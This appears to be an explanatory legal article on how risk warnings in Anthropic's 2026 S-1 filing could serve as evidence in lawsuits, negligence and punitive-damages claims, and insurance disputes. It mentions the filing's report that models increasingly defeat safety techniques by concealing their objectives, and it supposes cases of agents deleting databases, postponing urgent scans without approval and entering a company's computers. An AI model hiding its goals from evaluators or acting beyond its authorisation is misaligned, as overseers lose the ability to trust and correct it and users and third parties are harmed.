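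Investors normally have one year to sue under Section 11 after they discover, or should have discovered, a misstatement or omission, and no more than three years after the offering. They could therefore sue over the S-1 until about November 2029.

### Injury suits

People harmed by an AI system could use the S-1 more directly, as evidence against Anthropic. Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. But federal and California rules let a claimant use a company's own statements against it. Anthropic published the S-1 and its executives signed it, so the company could not keep out a relevant passage simply because it wrote the document for investors.

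Mowshowitz criticized the existential-risk sentence for its passive voice, which weakens it as evidence of the risk itself. If a claimant offered it as proof that AI threatens humanity, Anthropic could reply that it had only reported other people's concerns. The sentence would still be good evidence that the company had heard those concerns, whether or not they were correct.

A judge can also exclude evidence if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. In a suit over a deleted database, a reference to human extinction would alarm the jury without helping it decide anything, so Anthropic would have a good chance of keeping it out. The same argument would be weaker in a case about a biological weapon.

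Suppose a criminal uses Claude to help make a toxic gas that injures 50 people. To win a negligence case, the victims would generally have to show that Anthropic owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused their injuries. A duty usually depends partly on whether the company could foresee that kind of harm.

Anthropic's statement that its best models "have demonstrated" abilities that could help people develop chemical weapons would be strong evidence on that point. It would also make it harder to argue that the criminal's conduct was too unexpected for the company to bear any responsibility. Nolan also quotes Anthropic's statement that "bad actors have already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" with AI, which a victim of a later cyberattack could use in the same way.

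A company can foresee a harm without being negligent. Under the test Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose a filter costs $2 million a year and would prevent a $100 million accident. If the chance of the accident is 5% a year, the expected loss is $5 million and the company should buy the filter. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is $1 million and skipping the filter is reasonable.

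The quoted warnings do not give a probability, the size of a loss or the cost of a precaution. A careful developer might have to publish the same warnings as a careless one, because some danger would remain even with safeguards in place. To prove negligence, the victims would need other evidence, such as test results, staff complaints or proof that competitors used a safeguard Anthropic did not.

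The plaintiffs would also have to prove causation. Anthropic wrote that its models could provide meaningful help, which does not show that Claude helped this criminal. If he had copied the recipe from a textbook and asked Claude only to translate the safety label, he would probably have made the gas anyway. The conversation logs would be far more relevant to causation than the prospectus.

Because the S-1 dates from October 2026, someone injured in August 2026 could use it only as evidence of what Anthropic already knew at the time of the injury. The words "have demonstrated" do not specify when the models first showed these abilities, so the claimant would have to establish the date from Anthropic's internal records.

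### Warning investors but not users

A company may also have a duty to warn people about the dangers of its products. A prospectus is a poor way to warn them, since most users will never read one. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argued that AI needs a second prospectus because the first focuses on the risks to shareholders.

A claimant could compare the warnings Anthropic gave investors with those it gave users, as the FTC might in its own inquiry. If the company had told investors that an agent could cause irreversible damage but told customers that it was safe to leave unattended, the contrast could be very persuasive. But Anthropic also publishes usage instructions and safety reports on its models, so it could argue that it warned users in those documents.

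The claimant would then have to show that a better warning would have prevented the injury. A business owner might testify that she would have backed up her database or required approval before the agent deleted anything. The people injured by the gas could not argue that they would have acted differently, because they were not using Claude, and a warning is unlikely to have deterred the man who attacked them.

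### Punitive damages

Punitive damages require much worse conduct than negligence. In California, a claimant who seeks them for a company's disregard for safety must show by clear and convincing evidence that the company consciously ignored the danger and that its conduct was despicable. An officer, director or other senior manager must have taken part in the conduct or approved it.

The S-1 could help prove that Anthropic's leaders knew about a danger, but it would not prove that they ignored it. The same filing describes the company's safeguards, and Anthropic could also present evidence of the models it had delayed or restricted.

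Punitive damages usually rest on much more specific evidence than general risk language, as the best-known California case shows. In 1981 an appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Ford's own crash tests had revealed the weakness, and the company had decided against inexpensive fixes. Claimants against Anthropic would need similar evidence, such as a test showing that a particular model helped users make a weapon, and proof that the company decided to release it anyway.

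One passage in the S-1 could point them toward such evidence. Nolan reports that Anthropic described its models as getting better at defeating some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. The company said its ability to measure how well the models follow human intentions "may decline as a result". If Anthropic later relied on one of those measurements when releasing a model, and the model hurt someone, the victim's lawyers would ask how much the company's executives had trusted the result.

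An award of punitive damages would also fall entirely on Anthropic in California, where the law does not let insurers pay them.

### Notice to customers and their directors

Businesses that use Claude could face claims too. If a hospital let a Claude agent reschedule appointments without approval and the agent postponed an urgent scan, the patient could sue. The patient could argue that the hospital should have known the risk, because Anthropic had publicly warned about AI systems "taking consequential actions with less human oversight".

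A court would probably not assume that a hospital had read its software supplier's prospectus. A large customer that reviews its suppliers' finances would find it harder to deny having read it. An email from the hospital's lawyer forwarding the risk factors to management would show that the hospital actually knew about them.

Even then, the warning would prove only that the hospital knew AI agents can make mistakes, not that using one for appointments was unreasonable or that a human scheduler would have done better. If the agent had wrongly postponed 12 appointments the previous month, the hospital's own records of those postponements would be far better evidence.

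Anthropic could also quote the warning in disputes with its customers. If the hospital sought to recover its losses, the company might argue that the hospital knowingly accepted the risk. The hospital could answer with any advertisement or sales presentation in which Anthropic encouraged that use. Free Press Journal notes that Anthropic described responsibility for agents' actions as uncertain, so neither side could rely on the S-1 to settle the matter.

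The hospital's directors would be harder to sue. If the hospital were a Delaware corporation with shareholders, the shareholders could bring the same kind of oversight claim that Anthropic's directors might face. But a general warning from a supplier is weak evidence that a board knowingly ignored a problem.

A 2009 Delaware case against Citigroup's directors is a close parallel. Shareholders argued that the board had ignored newspaper articles, failures of mortgage lenders and other public signs of trouble before the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages. The court dismissed the claim that directors had failed to oversee the risk, because those signs did not show that the board had knowingly neglected its duties.

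In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), by contrast, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company, after its contaminated products killed three people. Shareholders had alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A hospital board that let AI agents make medical decisions but never asked for reports about errors could face the same kind of claim. The S-1 would add little to that claim, because patient safety is an obvious concern for a hospital even without Anthropic's warning.

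### Disputes with insurers

An insurer might argue that a company can't insure against a danger it has already announced. But the law is mainly concerned with losses that have already become certain. An owner can't buy fire insurance for a house that is already burning, but people routinely buy it knowing that houses can burn. A general warning about AI likewise identifies a known risk, not a certain loss.

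The California Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Montrose Chemical Corp. v. Admiral Insurance Co.* (1995). Before Montrose, which made the pesticide DDT, bought the policies in dispute, it had received a government letter naming it as potentially responsible for pollution. The court held that the letter did not automatically rule out coverage, because Montrose's liability was still uncertain. Anthropic's warning about a possible catastrophe is far less specific than that letter.

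The possible shortfall in coverage that Zeballos-Roig reported would not help an insurer much either. A policy can cover a loss and still have too low a limit to pay for all of it. What the policy covers would normally depend on its wording, whatever the customer later told investors about the amount of coverage.

Professional liability and cyber policies often exclude claims arising from specific acts or incidents that the customer knew about before the policy began and could reasonably have expected to lead to a claim. Suppose Anthropic learned in August that one of its models had entered a company's computers, bought a new policy in September, and received that company's claim in December. The September insurer might refuse to pay.

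Anthropic could avoid a gap in coverage by telling its earlier insurer about the break-in while the old policy was still in force. Many policies then treat a later claim as if it had been made during that policy's term. The S-1's disclosure of actual incidents could therefore matter in an insurance dispute, because it helps establish what the company knew and when.

Insurers can also challenge the answers on a policy application. In California, a customer that conceals or misstates an important fact can lose the whole policy, even if it did so by accident. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued an electronics manufacturer that had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The manufacturer agreed to cancel its cyber policy from its start date, which left it without coverage for a ransomware attack.

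A business that uses Claude could face the same problem. The outcome would depend on the question and on the business's answer, which would matter more than Anthropic's warning.

| Question on the application | Customer's answer | Could the insurer cancel the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI agents change live systems without human approval? | "No", but they do | Probably, if the answer affected the price or the decision to insure |
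| Do you know of any incident that could lead to a claim? | "No", and it knows only Anthropic's general warning | Probably not |
| Do you know of any incident that could lead to a claim? | "No", but its agent deleted a client's files last week | Probably |
| No question about AI | None | Much harder, unless the customer hid an important fact that the insurer couldn't reasonably have known |

A customer could sometimes use the S-1 against its insurer. California law does not generally require customers to volunteer facts that the insurer already knows or should know. An insurer that had read Anthropic's warnings and knew that a customer used Claude would struggle to argue that it had no reason to ask about AI agents.
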